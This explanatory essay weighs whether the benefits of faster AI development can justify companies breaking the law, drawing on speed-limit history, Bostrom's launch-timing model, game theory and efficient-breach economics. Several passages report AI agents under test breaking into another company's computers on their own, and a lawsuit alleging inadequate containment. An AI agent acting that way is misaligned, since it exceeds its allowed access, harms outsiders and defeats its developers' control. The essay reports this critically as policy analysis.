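# Whether faster AI development justifies breaking the law

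## What the question asks

"Move fast and break things" was an internal motto of Facebook, the company now called Meta, until 2014. In 2026 critics of the technology industry apply it to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of those companies have broken laws or are accused of it. Some people think this is acceptable because they expect it to bring a very beneficial technology sooner. Others think it is wrong, and some doubt that breaking the law saves any time.

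### How a software motto became a charge against AI companies

The motto began as advice to programmers. Fell's *As Mark Zuckerberg Turns 30, His 10 Best Quotes as CEO* dates one wording to October 2009: "Unless you are breaking stuff, you are not moving fast enough." In a hiring pitch published the same month (Hempel, 2009), Facebook told applicants that it would rather "break a few things" than move slowly, and that hundreds of millions of people might be using a programmer's code the night after he wrote it.

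In 2012, as Facebook prepared to sell shares to the public, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the motto to investors. In Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, Zuckerberg (2012) described how engineers release small changes quickly and learn from what goes wrong. He drew five values for running the whole company from these habits, including "Move Fast". He wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." In his examples, the things that break are software. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* transcribes a clip of a younger Zuckerberg putting the idea more broadly in a lecture hall. He thought it more useful to make things happen and apologise later than to get every detail right first.

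Zuckerberg told developers at a conference on April 30, 2014 that Facebook had dropped the motto "Move fast and break things" because fixing the bugs "was slowing us down" (Associated Press). Facebook also guaranteed that the core interfaces on which outside developers built their apps would stay stable for two years, and promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours (The Next Web, 2014). The new motto was "Move fast with stable infrastructure". In remarks that Business Insider quoted, Zuckerberg conceded that it was less catchy than the old one, but said that stable infrastructure kept the company moving forward "even if we move a little bit slower upfront." One point now in dispute about AI is whether breaking the law slows a company down in the way that broken software does.

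Five years after Facebook dropped the slogan, the business magazine Fortune still used it in the headline of a commentary by Lashinsky (2019), *Why ‘Move Fast and Break Things’ Is Out*. In an undated essay, *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that the company was right to retire the slogan because people so often misunderstood it. He compares Facebook to a hiker who has climbed the nearest peak, sees higher ones beyond it and has to go down into a valley to reach them. Facebook stood on such a peak when only college students could join, and it risked driving them away by opening the site to everyone. On Bosworth's reading, a company should be willing to break its own successful product. That is much easier to defend than breaking something that belongs to somebody else, and the dispute over AI is mostly about losses that fall on outsiders.

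John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, reads the motto as expressing "contempt for the public at large". He argues that this attitude survived the rewording and shows in Meta's resistance to controls on AI. He sees a purer form of it in Marc Andreessen, an investor and Meta board member, who declared in a 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Six days earlier, Lansing (2026), in *Move Fast And Break Things, Quietly*, had applied the motto to the data centres and factories that AI companies want to build in American cities, shortly after Oakland, California, halted new data centres for a year. Lansing complains that the companies still have the same ambitions despite their new marketing.

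The residents in Lansing's account objected to health effects, higher utility bills and big technology companies moving into their city. A data centre can bring all of these even if it has every permit it needs. People now use the motto without distinguishing between two complaints, that a company has done harm and that it has broken the law.

### Illegal conduct and harmful conduct

Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. According to John Q's post on the history of British speed limits, these laws were a response to steam traction engines, which people feared would frighten horses. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, and repealed the rest of the laws in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen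 cars.

A limit of 14 miles per hour replaced them, and soon after that the limit rose to 20. Cars spread among the upper class, drivers largely ignored the limit, and Parliament scrapped it in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. A limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas followed in 1935. This time the police enforced it, and drivers received more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year, though we can't tell from one year's figures how much of that fall was due to the limit.

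Someone who drove at 25 miles per hour along an empty country road in 1925 broke the law but hurt nobody. Driving at 50 through a crowded town was illegal in 1930, broke no speed limit in 1934, and was illegal again by the end of 1935, yet it put everyone in the street at about the same risk in all three years.

Proving that someone broke the law therefore does not prove that anyone was hurt, and a practice can be unsafe even if no law forbids it. Some rules, however, work only if nearly everyone follows them, so a single breach may do no damage even though widespread breaches do a lot.

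The same history illustrates regulatory lag, the time the law takes to adjust to a new technology. People usually invoke lag to criticize old rules that hold a new technology back, which is how Andreessen uses the red flags. Lag can also leave the law too weak. Britain had dangerous mass traffic before it had a speed limit that the police were ready to enforce, and most of the people harmed by the delay were pedestrians.

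### Three kinds of violation

A violation here is any conduct that breaks a law in force. Violations differ a good deal in how much the company knew and what it chose to do.

A company might knowingly break a clear rule, for example by running gas turbines at a data centre without a permit it knows it needs.

A company may act on a reading of unsettled law that a court later rejects. For example, it might copy pirated books to train a model, believing that copyright law allows this, and then lose the case. Even a good lawyer could not have been sure how the court would rule, but the ruling normally applies to what the company has already done.

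A company may also fail to restrain a system that does something illegal. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers with little human direction, have made this a practical matter. California sued the AI company OpenAI in November 2026 after agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did this on their own, so the case depends on what the company knew and what it failed to do. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. These allegations have not been proven. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI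 said the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

How much blame a company deserves depends on how it came to break the law. If it ignored a clear rule, the violation was a choice. If it lost an honest argument about unsettled law, it took a legal risk, and how harshly to judge it depends on how good the argument was and whether it could have asked permission first. If its AI system escaped its control, blame depends on whether a competent developer would have seen the danger and prevented it.

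The appeal to speed also fits some cases better than others. Executives can decide that a permit is not worth the wait. An attack by their agents on another company would be a less direct result of their choices, because they decide only how much time to spend on containment before the test, and an illegal act may or may not follow.

The borders between the categories can be disputed. A company accused of deliberately breaking a clear rule will often answer that the rule was unclear or that an exemption applied. If that answer is sincere and reasonable, the company's conduct looks much more like a mistaken reading of unsettled law.

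### Three questions that people run together

Three groups face different versions of this question. Executives and employees have to decide whether their company may break the law to develop AI faster. Regulators and prosecutors, who choose which violations to pursue, have to decide whether the state should tolerate it when a company does. Legislators have to decide whether the law should change.

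A person can consistently want a law changed and deny that anyone may break it in the meantime. A British motorist of 1925 who thought the limit of 20 miles per hour absurd could write to her member of parliament, campaign for repeal, and still drive at 20. She could judge that the rule did more harm than good without claiming the right to ignore it. That claim concerns who gets to decide when a rule stops binding people, and she might well think this should not be left to each driver, since many drivers are sure of their own judgement and some of them are wrong. Britain saw both campaigning and disobedience. John Q credits a small, wealthy lobby of car owners and manufacturers with hastening the repeal of 1896, whereas the abolition of 1931 came after years in which drivers had disregarded the limit.

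Other combinations of answers are also consistent. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital may be right to break the speed limit, even if the limit is good and should stay as it is. Police officers who let a motorist off for doing 31 in a 30 zone need not think he was entitled to do it; they may just have better uses for their time. Someone who breaks a law on principle can accept that the state should punish her.

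If Andreessen is right that slowing AI leads to deaths, legislators have a strong reason to remove rules that slow it without protecting anyone. Concluding that a company may break such a rule requires further premises, including that the violation would make the technology arrive sooner and that a company that stands to profit is fit to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### Gains, losses and legal remedies

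Most defences of speed appeal to aggregate benefit, the sum of gains over everyone affected, however small each gain is, while most objections point to concentrated harm, a heavy loss to a few people who may share little of the benefit. The same project can produce both. Suppose a model is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million users, and building it costs 1,000 people $100,000 each. Over one year, the users gain $1 billion and the 1,000 people lose $100 million, for a net gain of $900 million. Whether that net gain justifies their losses is a moral question that can't be settled by adding up the figures.

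California's complaint contains both ideas. The state's Attorney General grants that AI has "great potential to achieve scientific breakthroughs" and to boost economic growth, but objects that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. British roads in 1934 are a starker example, since barely 10 per cent of households owned a car and most people killed on the roads were not in one.

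The law can attach money to an act in two ways. A price is a payment that makes the act permissible, while a sanction is a penalty for an act that stays forbidden. A motorist who puts £5 in a parking meter buys the right to park there, but paying a £5 fine for blocking a fire exit doesn't buy the right to block it. The motorist can therefore pay to use the meter every day, but the council will eventually tow a car that keeps blocking the exit.

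Courts have remedies besides fines. Damages are money that a wrongdoer pays to the person harmed, usually after the event and in proportion to the loss. An injunction is an order to stop doing something or do it differently, and a company that disobeys one risks further punishment for contempt of court. A company that expects only to pay damages can estimate the amount and carry on as before, but under an injunction it can't lawfully do so.

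California has asked for an injunction against OpenAI, civil penalties, and an order to remove what the state calls a public nuisance. According to Boone, the attorney general also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. If OpenAI only had to pay for Hugging Face's losses, it could go on testing as before, but the orders California seeks would make it change how it works.

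There are five competing views on whether faster AI development can justify breaking the law. The first emphasizes the losses from delay and the advantage it gives rivals. The second treats a legal penalty as a price that a company may choose to pay, and the third holds that outdated law changes because someone breaks it. The other two views oppose these. One holds that companies must obey the law while they try to change it, and the other holds that benefits to many do not excuse harm to a few. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact: whether breaking the law saves time, whether companies can compensate the people they harm, whether violations stay rare and small, and whether the legal process could be made faster instead.

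## The case for speed: what delay costs and what rivals gain

Two arguments for building AI quickly can also serve as excuses for breaking the law. One is that during any delay, people go on dying of diseases that better technology might cure. The other is that a company or country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument from delay in detail. He became known partly for warning that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for the people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

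### Why a 97 per cent risk could look worth taking

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 per cent a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live another 1,400 years on average, roughly (1 ÷ 0.0007).

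Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. More generally, p may be as high as 1 − (years of life without ÷ years of life with).

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a world in which superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and only raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The highest acceptable risk is then one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would rise to two thirds.

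A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40, but hardly anyone would trade 40 years for that chance. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his later models, he tries to account for this reluctance.

### How long to wait

If safety research makes AI less dangerous over time, launching it later is less likely to kill everyone, but some people will die before the launch. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year until then, and that safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage every year.

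If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, it drops by 2.5 percentage points in the first year of waiting. That adds about 35 years of expected life per person (0.025 × 1,400). But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, each losing an even chance of living another 1,400 years, which reduces the average by about 17 years per person. Waiting is therefore better at first. As the risk shrinks, each further cut is smaller, and the people who die in the meantime lose a better chance of those extra years. The gain and loss balance after almost nine years, when the risk is down to 32 per cent.

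Bostrom's general formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk decays. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

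| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting gains little when progress is almost zero and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. A lower starting risk shortens the delay. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress of 5 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

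These results are based on counting a year of life a thousand years from now the same as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, at which a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth of a year now. In the example above, this lengthens the best delay from nine years to about fifteen. It also lowers the limit in the simplest model from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. But discounting can also shorten the best delay. If life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, impatient people want the better life to start soon, and the best delay falls to about six years.

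Bostrom also values each extra year of life less the more years a person already has, which again favours waiting. He finds that long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. That general pattern holds when he changes the model, but the figure of 97 per cent does not.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With the same starting risk and safety progress, and no discounting, someone who can expect 60 more years does best if the launch waits almost 15 years, while someone with six years left does best if it happens immediately. The poor and the sick have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the old and the sick may not live to see a safer attempt. Bostrom concludes that the best date comes sooner if we give priority to the worse off, as many theories of social policy do.

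Bostrom considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the world should wait longer. He rejects it because he thinks long life seems unattractive only while old age brings illness and loneliness. Someone who disagrees with him about this can accept all his arithmetic and still choose a later launch date.

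Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the wait before full deployment into two phases. Until AI of the critical capability exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of this second phase, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he wants the length of the pause to depend on the results of safety tests.

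Bostrom's advice favours haste only in the early stage. A company that skips a permit to finish a data centre sooner is at least speeding up that stage. But if it skimps on containment when it tests its most capable agents, it saves time at the stage where Bostrom would take longer.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and leaves future generations and more exotic matters, such as the moral status of digital minds, for later work. Leaving out future generations makes a large difference. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

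He also stresses that nobody fully controls the date, and that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

That disclaimer doesn't satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls it "a kind of deniability clause" and says that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because powerful people may treat the calculation as advice. This is a little harsh, since the subtitle of Bostrom's paper restricts it to "existing people". Häggström's complaint about preferences is harder to answer. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey on this, but a model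 of what is good for people should take some account of what they want.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent, which he thinks betrays a "shockingly elitist mindset". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) had developed the point a year earlier, with the example of a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does at least ask. Häggström accepts that AI companies can't ask everyone individually, because hardly any large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

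Consent matters for lawbreaking because legislation is one of the main ways the public accepts or refuses a risk. A company that breaks a law written to keep AI safe overrides the public's refusal of a risk. This is harder to say of older laws, such as copyright statutes written decades ago. The legislators who wrote them were not voting on whether to have superintelligence, so a company that infringes copyright may wrong authors without defying any public decision about AI.

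Häggström also warns against judging each risk separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström points out that the risks would add up if companies applied that figure to every new model. After 35 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. A company that excuses each violation of the law separately can make the same mistake.

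Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. His simplest model therefore treats a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone the same as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the certain killing mass murder. Yet if future generations matter at all, the risk to everyone is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas about 240 million people would survive the certain killing and could rebuild.

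A defender can answer that the model measures only life expectancy, not what is permissible. She can add that killing selected people differs morally from running a risk that everyone shares, and that it leaves a few people with everything and most with nothing. These answers are fair, but a model that can't show whether killing 97 per cent of humanity is permissible also can't show whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

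### From an earlier cure to a broken law

Even if Bostrom is right about the best launch date, anyone who uses his argument to excuse breaking the law still has to show that the particular violation makes the benefit arrive sooner.

Each day, 170,000 people die. Suppose AI will eventually cure whatever causes 1 per cent of those deaths. Each day sooner that the cure arrives would save 1,700 lives. If a hypothetical company brought it forward by one day by running gas turbines without a permit, its defenders could weigh those lives against dirtier air around the data centre. But if the company already had enough electricity and was waiting for chips, the turbines would save no time and therefore no lives.

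Even a real time saving may not help patients. Suppose the turbines let the company finish its model 30 days early, but a rival would have finished an equally good one 10 days after that. The world then gets a model that good only 10 days sooner. If the cure still has to wait for a clinical trial with a fixed starting date, patients gain nothing. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates slowly, because most new treatments need extensive trials and then time to spread around the world.

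The defender might say that she doesn't need certainty, because even a 1 per cent chance of bringing the cure forward by a day saves 17 lives on average, which may outweigh the harm the violation does. But small chances of disaster count in the same way. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. So a violation that brought the cure forward by one day and raised the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 1,700 lives but cause 8,000 expected deaths.

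Häggström is right to distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, since we can make them support almost anything by adjusting a probability that nobody can measure. A company has a much better case for breaking the law if it can name a specific delay that the violation removed.

### If one company obeys and its rival doesn't

A company might also say that it would lose too much by obeying the law while its competitors break it. We can model this as a game in which two companies, A and B, each decide whether to obey. The numbers are invented and show how well each company does, with A's result first.

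| | B obeys | B breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the law** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B obeys, A gets 4 by breaking the law and 3 by obeying. If B breaks the law, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by obeying. So A does better by breaking the law whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both break it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

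Now suppose the state takes 2 points from every violator. If B obeys, A gets 3 by obeying and 2 by breaking the law. If B breaks the law, A gets 1 by obeying and 0 by breaking it too. Obeying is now the better choice in both cases, so both companies obey and get 3 each. The penalty also has to be likely. Breaking the law gains a company 1 point before any penalty, so a 2-point penalty deters only a company that thinks it has more than an even chance of being penalized.

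A company that sincerely cites competition to justify breaking the law should welcome strict enforcement against the whole industry, itself included, because every company would be better off. If it lobbies against enforcement, it probably expects to win by breaking the rules.

The table also covers only the two companies. If both copy pirated books, neither gains on the other, and both harm the authors. The copying might still be worthwhile if it brought useful AI sooner, but that defence relies on the argument from delay, not on the rivalry.

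The penalty makes every company obey only if it applies to all of them. If B is in another country and can ignore the penalty, B will break the law. Company A still does better by obeying, since it gets 1 instead of 0, but B gets 4 and pulls ahead. If A's government dropped the penalty, both companies would break the law and get 2 each. A government that cares mainly about keeping up with foreign companies therefore has a reason to relax its rules, but A has no such reason to break them while the penalty stands.

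### The race with China

In the United States, the foreign rival in this argument is nearly always China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that a patchwork of state AI laws might undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged officials to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

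Politicians have used the same argument. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation.

All of these people were talking about what the law should be. None of the companies claimed in these statements that competition with China entitled it to ignore an existing law. An executive who uses that competition to excuse a violation is making a national security decision that the government has so far declined to make.

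Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also thinks governments should reject the argument that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured the lead. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it works only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down enough to matter, and if getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

As evidence on whether leads last, he cites a site where users compare the answers of different models. On that site, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Costs were falling, many developers published their models, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

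This evidence is less decisive than Abiri suggests. If a lead is only a few months long, a rule that delays companies by that much could erase it. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. If that happens, a small lead could grow instead of fading, and we can't tell from 2024 figures whether it will. Bostrom gives another reason to want a lead. He most favors a pause in which the front runner uses its lead to take extra precautions, which it can't do if everyone is level.

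Abiri points out that Chinese developers also face rules that can slow them down. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed one. An American company can't assume that its Chinese rivals are unregulated. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing US banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

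On security, he argues that new capabilities spread quickly, so a country that develops AI quickly without safeguards soon gives its adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and perhaps biological weapons. This is a strong reason to keep rules on testing and security, but it has much less to do with copyright or building permits, which were never meant to protect a country from its enemies.

### Calls to slow down, and a lawsuit over them

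During 2026, many people inside the AI companies began to use the argument about rivals to support slowing down. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic's conditions were agreement from other developers around the world and a way to enforce it.

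In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' computers, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause. They said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone.

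In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he believed that no company had solved enough of the safety problem "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate what their agents had done, but Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models in the meantime. This could be hypocrisy, but it is also what we would expect from the game. If we replace "obeys" with "slows down" in the table, each company prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race but still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

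There is also a less flattering explanation for the calls. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes critics who fear that safety rules will entrench OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the lawyers and security staff to comply, while start-ups don't. Both explanations could be true. They don't change how dangerous the technology is, but they are a reason to have someone other than the market leaders write the rules.

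Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to compete less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development.

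On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They have not proved either claim, and publicly supporting an idea is not obviously the same as making a deal.

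In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting the work. He may have meant that the work was already lawful.

Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same story, reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself. But the employees who signed the July statement said competition prevents companies from slowing down alone. In the table, a company that slows down while its rival races gets 1, the worst result.

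The plaintiffs don't mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A legal limit on all developers would work like the penalty in the game, without the companies having to agree on anything among themselves. Amodei has proposed binding rules of this kind, modelled on US aircraft regulation. Foreign developers could still escape them, which is why the July statement asked for an international effort.

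The lawsuit is awkward for anyone who thinks great benefits can excuse breaking the law. If a company may infringe copyright because faster AI will save lives, then companies that sincerely expect a catastrophe may break antitrust law to slow AI down. Executives in both cases would be trusting their own estimates of enormous stakes, and at least one of those estimates would have to be wrong. Anyone who thinks companies must obey the law whatever the stakes would also have to oppose an agreement to slow down that might prevent a disaster, if a court found it illegal and no government had granted a waiver.

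## The view that a legal penalty is a price

Anyone who defends a violation by pointing to the benefits of faster AI has to estimate what a future technology will be worth to the world. Some economists and legal scholars defend violations without that estimate. They argue that if a company pays for all the harm it does and still profits, its gain must be larger than everyone else's loss, so the violation leaves society better off.

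Suppose a company runs gas turbines without a permit. This does $3 million of harm to the neighbours and earns the company $5 million, because its data centre opens sooner. If it pays the neighbours $3 million, they are no worse off and the company keeps $2 million. If it had waited for the permit, nobody would have that $2 million. On this view, as long as the penalty matches the harm, the company will make the right choice by looking after its own profits, without any special insight into the public interest.

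### From broken contracts to broken regulations

The idea is most familiar from contract law. Suppose a factory agrees to sell a machine for $100,000 to a buyer who expects to gain $20,000 from the deal. Someone else then offers $150,000. The factory can accept the better offer, pay the original buyer $20,000 in damages and still make $30,000 more than it would have from the first sale. The original buyer gets the profit he expected, and the machine goes to the buyer who values it more. Economists call this an efficient breach. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, anticipated the idea in 1897 when he wrote that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't.

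The economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime in 1968. He treated offenders as ordinary people who break a law when they expect to gain more than they would by obeying it. Becker later recalled that he began thinking about this when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likely fine against the cost of the car park and parked illegally. In his model, the state shouldn't try to prevent every offence, because catching people is expensive and some offenders gain more than others lose.

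Two law professors, Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), turned this view into advice for managers in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*. Managers who received an unwelcome takeover bid sometimes sued the bidder under antitrust law, and the two professors thought these managers were defending their own positions at their shareholders' expense. They added that managers have no ethical duty to obey a regulatory law merely because it exists. They argued that the penalties Congress sets are "a measure of how much it wants firms to sacrifice" to comply, and that managers not only may but should break the rules when it is profitable. They excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves from this argument.

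In *Rotten to the Core*, Mokhiber attacks this view with the example of a FedEx driver who has to double-park to deliver a parcel. The company pays a $20 fine and carries on. Mokhiber objects that the same reasoning would cover fraud, pollution and price-fixing. The exception for acts that are wrong in themselves would presumably exclude fraud, but it is much less clear that it excludes price-fixing or pollution.

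*Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?*, an article on executives' duties, examines whether an efficient breach of regulatory law is possible. One difficulty is that the buyer of the machine chose to deal with the factory and could have insisted on a larger payment if it broke the contract, whereas the neighbours of a data centre made no such agreement.

### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty equal to the harm is enough only if the state catches every violator. Let h be the harm and q the chance that the state catches the company and makes it pay. For the company to pay for the harm on average, the penalty must be

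h / q

The basic formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of getting caught. If the harm is $3 million and the chance is one in four, the fine is $12 million. According to an encyclopedia article on FindLaw, the formula dates back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and the best fine is usually lower for people who dislike risk, partly because they are easier to deter.

The table shows what a company that cares only about profit would do at three penalties, with the same harm and the same chance of getting caught.

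| Penalty | Average cost to the company | If it gains $2 million by breaking the law | If it gains $5 million by breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $1 million | Breaks the law; society loses $1 million | Breaks the law; society gains $2 million |
| $12 million | $3 million | Obeys | Breaks the law; society gains $2 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | Obeys | Obeys; society misses a gain of $2 million |

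If the penalty is $4 million, the company will do $3 million of harm to gain $2 million. The violation also hurts any competitor that obeys the law. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* suggests that compliance costs are arguably unfair to a company whose rivals "accept light penalties as costs of doing business". But someone who holds the price view must also object to the $40 million penalty, because it prevents a violation that would have done more good than harm.

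Even the correct penalty leaves most victims without compensation. If the company commits four such violations and gets caught once, it pays $12 million, which equals the total harm. The victims of the other three violations receive nothing, and if the penalty is a fine, the $12 million goes to the state. By contrast, the original buyer of the machine got everything he had expected from the deal. In the company's case, "society is better off" means only that the total gain is larger than the total loss.

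### When payment can replace consent

In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained why the law sometimes lets people take first and pay afterwards. If a driver dents your car, a court decides what the damage is worth and he pays that amount, whether or not you would have accepted it. But he can't buy your car without your consent, however much he offers. Calabresi and Melamed called protection by payment a liability rule and protection by consent a property rule. Liability rules are useful where people can't reach agreement in advance. A driver, for example, can't negotiate with everyone he might hit.

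They also asked why a thief shouldn't just pay for what he took. They answered that if he owed only the value of the goods, anyone could force a sale that the owner has a right to refuse. The penalty for theft therefore has to be more than the goods are worth.

People who disagree about AI and copyright often disagree about whether developers must get permission before using a work or may pay afterwards. A developer can argue that nobody could negotiate with every author, so paying afterwards, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, is the practical solution. An author can reply that publishers license books every day and that she was entitled to say no.

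In his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, tried to work out when the law should charge a price and when it should impose a sanction. He thought economists overlooked that some misconduct should not be for sale, while lawyers overlooked that officials can't run an economy efficiently by giving orders. The Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty* includes a summary of the article.

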